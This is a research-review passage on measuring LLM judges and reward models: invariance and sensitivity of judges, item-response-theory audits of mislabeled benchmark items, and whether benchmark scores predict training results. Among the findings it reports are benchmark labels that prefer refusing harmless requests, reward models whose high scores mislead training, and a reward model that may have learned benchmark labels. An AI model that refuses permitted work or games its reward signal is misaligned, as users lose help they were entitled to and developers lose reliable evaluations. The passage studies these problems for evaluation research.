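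$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for surface edits}, \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for construct edits}$$

A judge that returns "good" for everything has an invariance $S$ of 1 and a sensitivity $R$ of 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the opposite scores. Testing only invariance would rank the constant judge above every real one, and averaging $S$ and $R$ would give both useless judges 0.5. Multiplying them would correctly give both judges zero, but in less extreme cases the product would still hide how a judge fails. For example, a judge with $S = 0.9$ and $R = 0.3$ has the same product as one with $S = 0.3$ and $R = 0.9$, although the first misses real changes and the second reacts to irrelevant ones.

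The experiment's construct was overclaiming in scientific text, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. One language model edited the sentences, and a model from another family checked the edits. Three people then judged whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, without knowing which version was the original. They agreed with one another on 85% of items. The researchers kept 246 construct edits and 96 surface edits that a majority had read as intended.

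Seven LLM judges graded the sentences, and the researchers applied their own cutoff to turn grades into verdicts. A cutoff that lets verdicts change easily raises $R$ but lowers $S$, so they compared the judges at cutoffs where $S$ was at least 0.90. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The judges almost always ignored edits they should have ignored, but they also missed about two thirds of the changes they should have noticed:

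| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
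| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges were more sensitive to edits that broadened a claim than to edits that made it sound more certain. Average sensitivity was 0.383 for broader claims and 0.262 for more certain ones. All seven judges showed this difference, though for one it was only 0.003. Training against such a judge would do little to preserve an assistant's hedges. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in people, who overlooked most factual errors in assertive answers.

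These numbers come from a narrow test. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and none was a leading model when the study appeared. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the average is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform. The edits were also deliberately small, and a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still recognize a wrong answer to a math problem.

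The high invariance also doesn't cover length. The researchers had planned two edits meant to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but dropped both because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the claims had stayed the same. One annotator often thought that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two rarely did. $S = 0.945$ therefore shows that the judges mostly ignored formatting, register and word order, but not whether they ignored padding.

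Some of the low sensitivity may come from the grading procedure. A judge that uses only a few grades may detect a small change but still give both versions the same grade, and one judge's grades allowed only two usable cutoffs. The judges also graded sentences on a scale, whereas most benchmarks ask which of two answers is better. Seeing both versions side by side might make a change easier to detect.

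Some evidence counts against that last explanation. The model that checked the edits saw both versions and judged whether the second claimed more. It recognized only 24.1% of the edits meant to widen a claim's scope and 8.8% of those meant to make it more certain. Not all of these edits had been confirmed by a person, and some probably failed, so the rates understate the model's sensitivity. But the annotators, who also compared the versions side by side, recognized about 85% of the construct edits they saw.

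Existing benchmarks already test both whether a reward model detects errors and whether its scores stay stable across differences that don't affect correctness. Chen and colleagues overlook this when they write that earlier research on judges had measured only the second property, invariance. RM-Bench compares answers in the same style to test whether a reward model detects an error, and answers in different styles to test whether style changes the result. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues require a reward model to score all the correct answers above the incorrect ones, and they check whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Chen and colleagues add separate measurements of the two properties, using edits whose effects people have confirmed.

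Making a judge more consistent may not make it more sensitive. Several runs of the same judge could all miss the same deleted hedge, although Chen and colleagues have not yet tested whether combining runs helps. Giving the judge a reference solution is more promising, at least when a correct solution exists. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted incorrect math answers in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, 6 when told to reason step by step, and 3 when also given a reference solution.

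## Finding wrong benchmark labels with item response theory

Surface-only predictors can show that a benchmark's labels are easy to guess, but not whether they are right. Even a few wrong labels can change the ranking of the best models, because their scores are close. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, were faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers revised those questions.

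Checking thousands of labels by hand is expensive. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer instead look for wrong labels by examining which models agree with each label. Land also helped build RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks they audit.

### The data and the four-parameter model

Land and Bikel collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The models date from 2023 to 2026 and include six reward models. An item is one question with its candidate answers and its reference label. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test reward models and judges. The other three benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and the MATH benchmark. Land and Bikel analyzed only whether each model's choice matched the label.

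Land and Bikel first removed 137 items whose most common answer was invalid or a tie, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. On 27 of those 1,685, that answer contradicted the label. They read these 27 by hand and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste.

For the remaining 19,164 items, the chance that a model matches the label is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

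- $\theta$ is the model's ability to pick the labeled answer across all the benchmarks.
- $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which $P$ is halfway between $c$ and $d$.
- $a$ is the item's discrimination.
- $c$ is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the label. Guessing would give one half on a pair, but an attractive wrong answer can push it lower.
- $d$ is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label.

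Setting $c$ to 0 and $d$ to 1 gives the two-parameter model. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits the same equation to 11 benchmarks. It calls $d$ an item's "feasibility" and attributes low values mainly to badly designed questions. But it used only 12 models, and the ceiling $d$ can also be low because a question is too hard for every model tested.

### Fitting the model in two stages

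Fitting everything at once would involve about 80,000 parameters, and the search could easily settle on a poor solution. Land and Bikel split the work:

1. They estimate the models' abilities from 16,300 anchor items. On these, success correlates at more than 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. This stage assumes that the labels are right, so it fixes $d$ at 1 and $c$ at the guessing rate.
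2. They hold the abilities fixed and fit $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to each of the 19,164 items separately.

The anchor rule excluded 97% of the items that the method later flagged, so suspicious labels had little influence on the ability scale.

Ranking items by their fitted ceiling would be the obvious next step, but it works poorly. The fit put $d$ above 0.999 for 12,357 items, which leaves almost nothing to rank them by. It also gave one mislabeled RewardBench 2 item a ceiling of 0.73, although a curve that fell towards zero described the responses better. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 0 and once with it forced to 1, and compare the average log-likelihood per model:

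$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

As ability increases, the curve can only rise if its ceiling is 1 and can only fall if its ceiling is 0. The method flags an item when $\Delta\ell$ is positive, which means the falling curve fits better.

### One item worked by hand

One RewardBench item is about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled as better is a list of 13 points, one of which wrongly says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The rejected answer is shorter and has no such error. The label came from GPT-4, which had scored the longer answer higher.

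Suppose 30 models judge this pair, ten each at abilities of −1, 0 and 1. The weak models tend to choose the long list, while the strong ones notice the error. The table compares these invented results with those for a hard item whose label is right:

| | Weak models that match the label | Middling | Strong | All | $\Delta\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette item | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 11 of 30 | 0.10 |
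| Hard item, correct label | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 30 | −0.06 |

For the etiquette item, a rising curve can't follow the falling shares. The best it can do is stay flat at the overall rate of 11/30, or 37%, which gives

$$\ell(d=1) = \frac{11 \ln 0.367 + 19 \ln 0.633}{30} = -0.657$$

A falling curve with $c = 0.64$, $a = 2.2$ and $b = 0.23$ reproduces the shares of 60%, 40% and 10%, so

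$$\ell(d=0) = \frac{12 \ln 0.6 + 8 \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.1 + 9 \ln 0.9}{30} = -0.557$$

The difference is 0.10 per model. Over 30 models, this makes the observed choices about 20 times as probable under the falling curve. With 114 models and the same shares, the factor would be about 90,000 if the models made their errors independently.

On each item, 11 of 30 models match the label, so we can't tell the items apart by counting disagreements. On the hard item, models that do better on other items match the label more often, as expected if the label is right. On the etiquette item, those models match the label less often, and the simplest explanation is that the label is wrong.

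### How many flagged labels are wrong

To test the indicator, Land and Bikel needed to know which labels were wrong. They had GPT-5.4 read arguments from up to three strong models on each side and classify each item's label as correct, wrong or subjective, with "unsure" as a last resort. For GPQA, they instead assumed that the expert-written labels were all correct.

By this standard, 95% of the top 200 items were mislabeled. That figure leaves subjective items out of the ranking altogether, so someone working down the full list would meet some of those as well. The last column below counts them as errors. It covers each detector's top 874 items, the number with a positive $\Delta\ell$:

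| Detector | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 874, wrong or subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of ceilings ($\Delta\ell$) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Classifier trained on the four parameters | 93.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98.0% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| GLAD | 94.0% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Low discrimination in the two-parameter model | 95.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
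| Disagreement among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Item response theory does slightly better than the best simple method, which ranks labels by how often the ten strongest models reject them. The simple method finds only seven fewer errors in the top 200, so most of the signal comes from strong models disagreeing with the label. Neither method finds every problem. GPT-5.4 also classed about 3% of the unflagged items, roughly 550, as wrong or subjective, so the flagged list contains only a little over half of the problems.

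The results also depend on having many models. Precision in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models but 71% with seven. Anyone repeating the audit needs each model's result on each item, which developers rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a public archive of 10.7 million item-level responses from 444 models.

### Where the wrong labels came from

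Land and Bikel traced the errors to three sources. The most common is a construction rule that marks one answer as better without comparing the two. In one RewardBench item, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The answer labeled as better offers advice such as using a smooth surface, while the rejected one recommends glue stick, a hotter print bed and several other specific remedies. The first answer was labeled as better because it was written for this question, while the second was written for a similar one.

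RM-Bench's hard comparisons are more problematic because the correct answer, which has the plainer style, is sometimes too short to be useful. One user asked for a Java program that tests whether a number is a power of three. The answer labeled correct describes an approach in one sentence and contains no code. The rejected answer is a working program whose explanation gets one exponent wrong. A reward model loses a point for preferring the working program, even though that is the better choice. The item response method flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons it could fit.

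Other errors came from older datasets. A JudgeBench item asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along the curve $y = 180 - x^2/45$ before it lands. The correct length is

$$\int_0^{90}\sqrt{1 + \frac{4x^2}{2025}}\,dx \approx 209.1 \text{ m}$$

The original textbook problem had this answer. The answer key changed to 198.7 m when the question was expanded to ten options for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and JudgeBench copied that key. Both answers in the JudgeBench pair, 198.7 m and 202.7 m, are wrong, but a judge earns a point for preferring 198.7 m.

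The remaining items have no single best answer. In one, the task is to write a slogan for an environmental charity, and both candidate slogans are reasonable. In another, from MATH, two of the four options differ only by a space in their code. Such items tend to rank lower on the list, which explains much of the fall in precision after the top 200.

The flags are unevenly spread:

| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Share |
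|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 596 | 5.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 139 | 10.0% |
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 86 | 3.2% |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 21 | 8.4% |
| Three factual benchmarks | 6,376 | 32 | 0.5% |

### A reward model that agrees with the mistakes

Two good judges will often agree on a correct label because they see the same merits in the answer. They don't have that reason to agree on a wrong label, so unusually high agreement with wrong labels suggests that a model has learned the labels themselves or the rule that produced them. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the labels, compared with 38% for the other reward models. On the factual benchmarks, reward models did not stand out from the other models.

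Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. One is accidental contamination, meaning that benchmark items ended up in the training data. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the model's developers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. The benchmarks draw on some of the same kinds of public data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also reports that the previous generation's dataset contained contaminated prompts and that its developers released a cleaned version. They started the V2 collection from that version, but it supplied only a small part of the pool.

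The other explanation is over-optimization for particular benchmarks. Developers may choose among models by their benchmark scores, or generate training data that resembles the benchmarks. A model could then learn a benchmark's labeling patterns without seeing its items. The V2 training data isn't public, so Land and Bikel couldn't check for overlap. They add that a model might share a benchmark's labeling rule for another reason. For example, training data that always treats a stronger model's answer as better would teach the rule behind many RewardBench labels.

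If the 40-point gap held on RewardBench 2, where the method flagged 10% of items, it would add about four points to the model's score, which could matter on a leaderboard.

### When strong models judge strong models

The 95% figure has a circularity problem. The indicator flags labels that strong models reject, and a strong model, given other strong models' arguments, then judges whether the flags are right. If these models share a preference, such as one for thorough answers, both steps will count labels that conflict with it as wrong.

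Land and Bikel refitted everything without GPT-5.4's own answers, and the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.999). The result therefore didn't depend on GPT-5.4's votes, but the other 113 models may share its preferences. Another concern is what "strong" means, because at least 60% of the anchor items are math questions. The ability scale therefore largely measures skill at math, but the method also uses it to decide which models' votes count on questions about recipes and slogans.

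This would do the most damage on contested pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, the benchmark labels the short one as better, and strong models increasingly favor the long one. The method would flag the label even though it matches what most people want. A label that follows a defensible minority view would look even more like a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge favored compliance over refusal when human raters were divided, and the RewardBench safety labels that Land and Bikel reviewed and judged wrong all preferred refusals. Some of these labels are plainly wrong, such as one that prefers refusing to help draft a legal notice to a neighbor about a fence. For borderline requests, though, the models' shared leaning toward compliance could produce the same pattern.

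Land and Bikel also read more than 500 items with a $\Delta\ell$ above 0.05 and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label where "subjective" would have been more accurate. Their own verdicts are also debatable. For example, they call one RewardBench label wrong because the preferred program, which should round an average to the nearest integer, rounds halves down, while the rejected program rounds them up. The two programs differ only on averages such as 2.5, which is equally near to 2 and 3. Unless the request includes an example that shows how to round halves, the preferred program follows an unusual convention, but the label isn't wrong.

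Human experts have confirmed the general approach on questions with known answers. Truong and colleagues flagged 50 items in each of nine benchmarks, using the related idea that success on a sound item should correlate positively with success on the others. Reviewers, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. None of the nine was a reward model benchmark, and preferences are harder to check than medical answers.

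The pattern can mislead even when the answers are known. The method flagged six of 165 GPQA items, which Land and Bikel treat as false alarms. On these items, weak models answered almost at random and strong models converged on a plausible wrong option. Reviewers can't tell such a question from a mislabeled one by the responses alone, so Land and Bikel offer the flagged items for review, not as corrections.

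### The human check of RewardBench

An earlier human check seems to contradict the audit. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 RewardBench items from those their ten best models most often got wrong. Three annotators, all senior computer science PhD students specializing in language processing, judged each item. Their majority vote agreed with the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50 items.

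If frequent disagreement from good models signals a wrong label, many of these labels should have failed. The size of the models that disagreed explains much of this conflict. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from base models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, and when models this small miss an item, the most likely reason is that the item is hard. Land and Bikel's method looks for labels that weaker models match more often than stronger ones do. In the worked example, the weak models matched the wrong label 60% of the time, so that item might never appear on a list of the items that weak models miss most often.

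The numbers are compatible too. With only 50 items, 49 agreements are consistent with an error rate of up to about 11% among items of this kind. The audit flagged only 3.2% of RewardBench. If the sampled labels had been wrong at that rate and the annotators had caught every error, they would still have agreed with at least 49 of the 50 about half the time. The check also covered no other benchmark, so it is not evidence that the labels on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons are correct.

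People and strong models may simply disagree about the flagged items. The 98% check can't rule this out, because it may have included few or none of them. A small annotation study could test it directly. Land and Bikel's review covered 54 RewardBench items with a $\Delta\ell$ above 0.05. The study would mix these with as many unflagged items and show them to several annotators who don't know the labels and may choose a tie. If the annotators reject the flagged labels, the labels are probably wrong. If they agree with the labels, the audit has flagged differences between human and model preferences rather than errors. If they split, the items don't belong in a benchmark that allows only one right answer.

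## Whether benchmark scores agree with other measures and predict training results

Even if all its labels are correct, a benchmark may not measure what a developer needs to know. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same construct and diverge from measures of other constructs. They should also predict how good an assistant becomes after training against the reward model.

### Two traits and two methods

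In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine convergent and discriminant evidence together. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and lists every correlation in a table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose people and a reward model each score 500 answers for helpfulness and safety, and the reward model has a separate output for each. Here are some invented results, with each measure's reliability in parentheses:

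| | Helpfulness, people | Safety, people | Helpfulness, reward model | Safety, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, people | (0.85) | | | |
| Safety, people | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpfulness, reward model | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.95) | |
| Safety, reward model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | (0.95) |

The reward model's scores correlate with people's at 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for safety, which is convergent evidence for both outputs. Both correlations exceed those between different traits measured by different methods (0.25 and 0.30), as they should. But the reward model's two outputs correlate with each other at 0.80, while people's ratings of the two traits correlate at only 0.20. Both outputs may reflect a single overall assessment of each answer, which a developer would miss by checking only the model's agreement with people.

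An LLM judge's scores on separate criteria can collapse into one factor in the same way, as in the halo effect that Sunkavalli found. A high correlation between criteria doesn't prove a collapse, but a collapse becomes the more likely explanation if people's ratings of the same answers distinguish the criteria and the judge's don't.

A shared method can also inflate the agreement between two judges. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had LLMs judge whether news summaries were supported by their source articles. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The LLMs tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time.

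If all items were equally hard and errors were independent, two judges that matched the labels this often would agree with each other on at most about 75% of items. Their 89% agreement suggests that the two LLMs relied on similar features, as Gehrmann concludes. Both might instead have been right on items where people guessed. But a dedicated model trained on the same kind of labels predicted them better than the LLMs did (a correlation of 0.59, against at most 0.50), so the labels contained some information that the LLMs missed.

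### What fifty-six benchmarks measure

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied an adapted version of Campbell and Fiske's approach to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, based mainly on what its creators had written, and ran 53 language models on every benchmark. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the better models had scores that were too similar and four because the rankings depended on whether models followed an answer format. For the remaining 48, they tested whether benchmarks with the same concept ranked the models similarly and whether benchmarks with different concepts ranked them differently.

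All fifty-six benchmarks test models' own answers rather than reward models, so the results show what can go wrong with a benchmark but don't measure how often those problems occur in RewardBench and its successors.

Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but often as much across concepts as within them, so the scores gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate constructs. Safety benchmarks for refusal, detecting unsafe content and bias often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks for the same concept. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several dimensions, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad.

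Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. As the benchmarks' creators intended, models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also used item response theory to test whether two latent variables predicted models' results on a pair of benchmarks better than one did. Adding the second variable raised AUROC by 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same concept and by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal one.

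Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered, but a model might say John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

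This finding means that a developer needs other evidence before attributing a higher BBQ score to reduced bias. It doesn't prove that BBQ measures reasoning, because Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once, and because the other bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another.

Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks also ranked models more similarly if an LLM judge scored both. Once the analysis accounted for this, measuring the same concept no longer predicted greater similarity. However, according to the paper's list of scoring methods, LLM judges scored only refusal benchmarks in this comparison, and they scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks. The analysis could therefore barely separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the concept. The best evidence that scoring method affects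 rankings comes from the exception, a multiple-choice refusal test. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks.

### Agreement between reward model benchmarks

In a smaller comparison, Malik and colleagues scored 17 reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part uses votes from Chatbot Arena and the other uses answers that a program can check. The correlations between the five sets of scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

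Much of this agreement comes from three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately made bad by training them on reversed labels. Any sensible benchmark would rank those three last. Without them, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and RewardBench in the published scores falls from 0.97 to 0.90, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes falls from 0.89 to 0.46. Among decent reward models, then, benchmarks with constructed right answers still agree with each other, but much less with human votes. These figures are rough because there are only 14 reward models, several of them closely related.

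This matrix also covers only one trait, so it provides no discriminant evidence. That would require testing whether, for example, a reward model's safety score on one benchmark agrees better with its safety score on another than with its math score.

### Early tests of prediction

A high benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the reward model will work in practice. Developers use reward models in RLHF, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). They also use them for best-of-N selection, where the assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks the one to show, without any training.

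Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied both uses in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. They measured a substitute's accuracy by how often it agreed with the true reward on answers from RewardBench. They measured the outcome as the gain in true reward from optimizing against the substitute, divided by the gain from optimizing against the true reward.

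The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The correlations are fairly high, but substitute reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different results, which is a problem for anyone choosing between two good reward models.

A simple theory says that this shouldn't happen. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If $\rho$ is the score's reliability, then

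$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$$

and each extra point of score brings $\rho$ extra points of true reward on average. A reliability of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 75%, and half of any gain in score is real. A reliability of 0.8 gives 85%, and four fifths of the gain is real. Accuracy would then reveal everything a developer needs to know about the gain.

Wen and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern. With one choice of true reward, using a substitute to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets rarely lowered the true reward. With another, it eventually lowered the true reward for nearly every substitute, including some with similar accuracy. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the substitutes' errors must have been systematic among the answers they scored highest. The study's PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the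 starting model, which probably made these errors more damaging than in ordinary RLHF.

Frick and colleagues measured training results with real users' votes. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of the same 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers used direct preference optimization to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on its choices. They then entered the copies in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The highest-rated copy would be expected to beat the lowest-rated one in about 56% of votes, and four of the nine copies had slightly lower ratings than the original model.

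A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many possible predictors, which makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but this correlation is unstable because the nine models were chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores and so cover a narrow range. The result is still evidence against using RewardBench to choose among its highest-scoring models.

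The 0.77 also has a shared-method problem, because Arena visitors, whose taste in style affects their votes, supplied both the benchmark labels and the final ratings. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the human-vote measures predicted them slightly less well, while the measures based on checkable answers predicted them as well as before. PPE's human votes are therefore moderate evidence about which reward models will produce assistants that Arena visitors like, but weaker evidence about which will produce assistants that answer correctly.

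### Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps

Benchmarks record only which answer scores higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this leaves out something RLHF depends on. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that an assistant actually gives to a prompt. It can be written as

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

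where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the assistant to prompt $x$. Reward variance is low when the answers the assistant is likely to give all get nearly the same score.

Training makes an answer more likely to the extent that it scores above the assistant's average. When the likely answers all score about the same, the variance of the reward is low and training initially changes the assistant very little. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also prevents these changes from speeding up quickly once training begins. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

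Suppose a question has four possible answers. The assistant gives A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never gives D, which is gibberish.

| Answer | True quality | Flat reward model | Steep reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The flat model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the steep model reverses B and C, so their accuracies are 100% and 83%. In the simplest version of the training, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, true quality initially rises in proportion to the covariance between score and quality over A, B and C. This covariance is 0.0033 for the flat model and 0.083 for the steep one, so the assistant initially improves 25 times as fast with the steep model, despite that model's lower accuracy. Training with either model would eventually lead the assistant to A.

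Rescaling the scores to a standard range wouldn't help, because D already stretches both models' scores from −1 to 1. Dividing by the spread among the assistant's own answers would help, but it would also magnify any noise in those small gaps.

Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The proof uses the same simplified assistant, and the theory assumes the algorithm calculates the exact direction of improvement instead of estimating it from samples. Their experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a substitute reward gave better results than training on the true one, because the substitute had higher variance.

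Accuracy still matters, because a steep reward model that gives the highest score to the wrong answer would quickly train the assistant to produce that answer. The theorem is about training speed, so a developer with unlimited time could wait for training with the flat model to work. The result also explains why benchmarks might predict best-of-N results better than they predict RLHF results. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a flat model that ranks answers correctly would do it perfectly.

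Reward variance depends on which answers the assistant tends to give, so the same reward model can have high variance for one assistant and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues prove that different assistants can need different reward models, which means no single leaderboard ranking could be right for all of them.

### RewardBench 2 and the reward model's lineage

Malik and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in use. In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to prompts from seven tests, including math, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. The answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which one a reward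 model picked.

They then used 17 reward models to train that same model with PPO. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. For comparison, a version trained with direct preference optimization scored 60.3. The best-of-N and PPO columns use different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
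| Two built from Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and did best at selecting answers, but they improved the assistant by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model but differ in later training, so models can be poorly matched even when they are fairly closely related. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the result.

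Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and training results is 0.72. That looks like good prediction, but it depends on the three models trained on reversed labels. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. Developers can use RewardBench 2 to avoid a very bad reward model, but in this experiment it could not identify the best of the decent ones. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

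Malik and colleagues don't establish why a reward model's lineage matters. One possible explanation is low reward variance, which researchers could test by measuring the spread of each reward model's scores on Tulu's answers. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, so reward models from different lineages may push the assistant towards different styles.

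### Two judges with the same score

An LLM judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, while the other is clinical. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but explains that the list makes it easier to scan. A benchmark counts this as correct, but an assistant trained with this judge could learn to write lists.

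Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores differed by no more than 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of science, coding, instruction following and other skills, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

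The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanations with reference explanations. When RRM-32B chose the right answer, its explanation failed to match the reference in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges they had used for training, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained assistant's results at 0.22 to 0.38, while a stricter score that also required a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

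That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still predicts better on every benchmark, but by much less, and six judges is a very small sample.

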